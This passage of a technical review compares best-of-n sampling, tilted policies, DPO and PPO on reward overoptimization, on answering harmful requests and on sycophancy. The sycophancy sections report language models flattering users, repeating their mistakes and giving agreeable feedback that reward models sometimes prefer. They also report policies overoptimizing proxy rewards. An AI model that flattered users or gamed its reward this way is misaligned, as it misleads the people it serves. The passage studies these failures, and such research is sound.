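The researchers varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward each method reached at any n or β. This peak grew roughly in proportion to √log M under both methods. The fit explained between 95% and 99% of the variation, and the percentages for the two methods differed by at most one point in any one setting. The pattern held for proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and with noisy labels. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, since log M fitted about as well as √log M for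 the smallest proxy.

Their theory explains why the method might matter so little. Suppose that gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all responses are candidate answers to a given prompt. Then no policy within K nats of the reference can raise the mean gold reward by more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit, K, reflects how far the policy may move, and the second reflects the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average a policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones. If p is one in 1,000, then 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6σ, and ten times as many allow at most 4.2σ. The bound covers any use of the labels, so it also applies to DPO. However, it treats generalization crudely, because it assumes the labels give no information about responses that nobody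 compared.

The experiment does not rule out two differences between the targets. Similar fits mean that the peaks grow with data in the same way, but their heights could still differ. The pool also excludes most of the responses on which tilting and best-of-n differ the most. A response that the model writes once in a million draws has less than a 1% chance of appearing in a pool of 8,192. Even if it did appear, tilting within the pool could make it at most 8,192 times as likely as it is in a single draw from the pool.

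### DPO and similar losses on the same labels

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compares the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses (SLiC's is a hinge loss) on the same preference data for summarizing Reddit posts. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to judge the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

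For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. With a small β, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. IPO stayed closer to the reference at the same β and overoptimized less, as its theory predicts. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of the policy's text.

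Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fits these win rates, but a quadratic in d, which is the curve for best-of-n, fits about equally well. The data therefore do not show whether DPO fails in the same way as reinforcement learning or best-of-n. The main experiments show that DPO overoptimizes, but they cannot show whether it does so more than reinforcement learning would, because they included no reinforcement learning run on the same labels.

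The comparison by He and colleagues comes closer to that test because its online preference methods and GRPO used the same reward model. The methods showed nearly the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

### Answers to harmful requests

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often policies gave dangerous answers, since average quality is a poor guide to this. The policies all started from the same fine-tuned LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. PPO and best-of-16 used the same reward model, and DPO was trained on the same mixture of instruction-following and safety preferences as that reward model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each policy answered instead of refusing, at a sampling temperature of 1. Only the first test set came from the same source as the safety training data.

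| Policy | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

Best-of-16 was the least safe of the three methods on every test set. PPO and DPO each refused at most about 5% of harmless requests, so their greater safety did not come from refusing everything.

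But the methods differed in how strongly they optimized the reward. Janiak and colleagues kept PPO's KL divergence from the starting model below 6 nats, because false refusals rose steeply beyond that, while best-of-16 can reach at most 1.84 nats. They also did not match the policies on proxy reward. When the reward favors refusing and the starting model rarely refuses, stronger optimization makes a policy safer with any of these methods.

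Part of the gap on DataAdvisor comes from having only 16 draws. If the starting model gives a harmful answer to a prompt with probability h, all 16 draws are harmful with probability h¹⁶. The average h over the prompts is 0.913, so the average of h¹⁶ is at least 0.913¹⁶, or 23%. Best-of-16 must therefore give harmful answers to at least 23% of the prompts, even with a perfect reward model. Matching PPO's 2.0% would take at least 43 draws.

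The same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.02% for BeaverTails, so it does not explain the gap there. The starting model may refuse some of those prompts often and others almost never, which would make extra draws less useful. The reward model may also rank some harmful answers above refusals.

Sampling temperature matters for a similar reason. Lowering it to 0.1 makes the draws more alike, and best-of-16 then answered 88.1% of the DataAdvisor requests instead of 73.9%. Changing the temperature changes the reference policy, even though the weights stay the same.

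DPO's rates were low even though coverage theory gives it weaker guarantees than reinforcement learning on responses outside the preference data. But they were not low for a second model. A Qwen2 model trained with DPO answered about 42% of the harmful requests in both BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. The Qwen2 experiments included neither PPO nor best-of-n, so they don't show whether those methods would have done better.

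The difference in length between PPO and best-of-16 is more puzzling, because they shared a reward model. On ordinary instructions, the judge rated 61% of the starting model's answers at least as concise as the reference answers. The figure was 62% for PPO, 51% for best-of-16 and 43% for DPO. If the reward model favors longer answers, that preference showed up in best-of-16's answers but not in PPO's. This is weak evidence, because the judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, matched human judgments of conciseness only 63% of the time, compared with 98% for safety.

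Janiak and colleagues also revisited the finding by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues that reinforcement learning reduces variety. An average of three diversity measures was nearly the same for the starting model (0.469), DPO (0.474) and PPO (0.480), but a measure based on the similarity of sentence embeddings showed less variety after most kinds of preference training. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues had also found that reinforcement learning carries over well to new kinds of prompts, and PPO's safety on DataAdvisor is consistent with that.

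### Sycophancy under one preference model

The most direct sign that two methods can push a behavior in opposite directions comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used the preference model that served as the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2. For best-of-n, they sampled up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. For reinforcement learning, they tested Claude 2 at successive points in its training.

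Mimicry, the rate at which a model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, fell under best-of-n and rose during reinforcement learning. Sycophantic answers to factual questions also fell under best-of-n, and sycophantic feedback on users' arguments rose during reinforcement learning.

The starting models differed even though the reward was the same, and this difference alone can change whether sycophancy rises or falls. Suppose that a good honest answer has a reward of 2, a sycophantic one 1 and a clumsy honest one 0. Two starting models are both sycophantic half the time. The first gives a good honest answer 40% of the time and a clumsy honest one 10%, while the second gives a good honest answer 10% of the time and a clumsy honest one 40%. The table shows how often each model is sycophantic after exact optimization.

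| Starting model | Before | Tilted policy, β = 1 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers mostly good | 50% | 31% | 13% |
| Honest answers mostly clumsy | 50% | 54% | 63% |

Both methods reduce sycophancy in the first model and increase it in the second, so these results do not establish a difference between the methods. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on details of the optimization that they leave to future work.

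A later experiment comes closer to holding the starting model fixed. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) used Starling-RM, a reward model trained on synthetic preferences. Fine-tuning OpenChat-3.5 against this reward model with reinforcement learning had produced Starling-LM, which gave slightly more sycophantic feedback. Best-of-n sampling from OpenChat-3.5 with the same reward model clearly reduced sycophancy as n grew.

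This could be a real difference between the methods, but the experiment did not match them on KL or proxy reward. Generalization could also explain the result. Best-of-n applies the reward model directly to the prompts that test for sycophancy, while a trained policy applies what it learned on other prompts. Starling-RM could prefer honest feedback on the test prompts even if training on other prompts made the policy more agreeable.

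Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward predicts if sycophancy will increase or decrease. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, even though the researchers had sorted the prompts using another model's answers. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its starting model across all prompts, but this combined result does not show whether PPO also affected the two groups in opposite directions.

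Sharma and colleagues also measured how much a sycophantic starting model limits best-of-n. They prompted a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers to each of their hardest misconceptions, and used the preference model to select one. The selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always prefers the truth would still have selected a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, when none of the draws was truthful. The preference model thus accounts for about two-thirds of the sycophantic answers, and the starting model for the rest.

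Recent evidence suggests that the starting model matters a great deal in ordinary training too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On all three benchmarks, the models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before preference training began. Training with DPO or a similar method raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Comparing a released model trained with DPO to one trained with reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence about either method, because the models' earlier training may account for most of the difference.

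### Harms too rare for these tests

Best-of-n and tilted policies differ most on rare responses with badly wrong rewards, and none of these comparisons measured such responses. Suppose one policy produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 responses and another does so twice in 10,000. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level would require about 235,000 responses from each policy. The largest safety test in Janiak and colleagues' study had 2,465 prompts.

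Part of this test could use a fixed pool of responses. Aouad and colleagues' pools contain about a million responses in total. If someone labeled the harmful ones, the weights would give their frequency under both best-of-n and the tilted policy, without new samples for every n and β. The pools would probably still miss harms much rarer than one in a million. Testing a trained policy would also require sampling from that policy, because it may often write responses that the original model almost never wrote.
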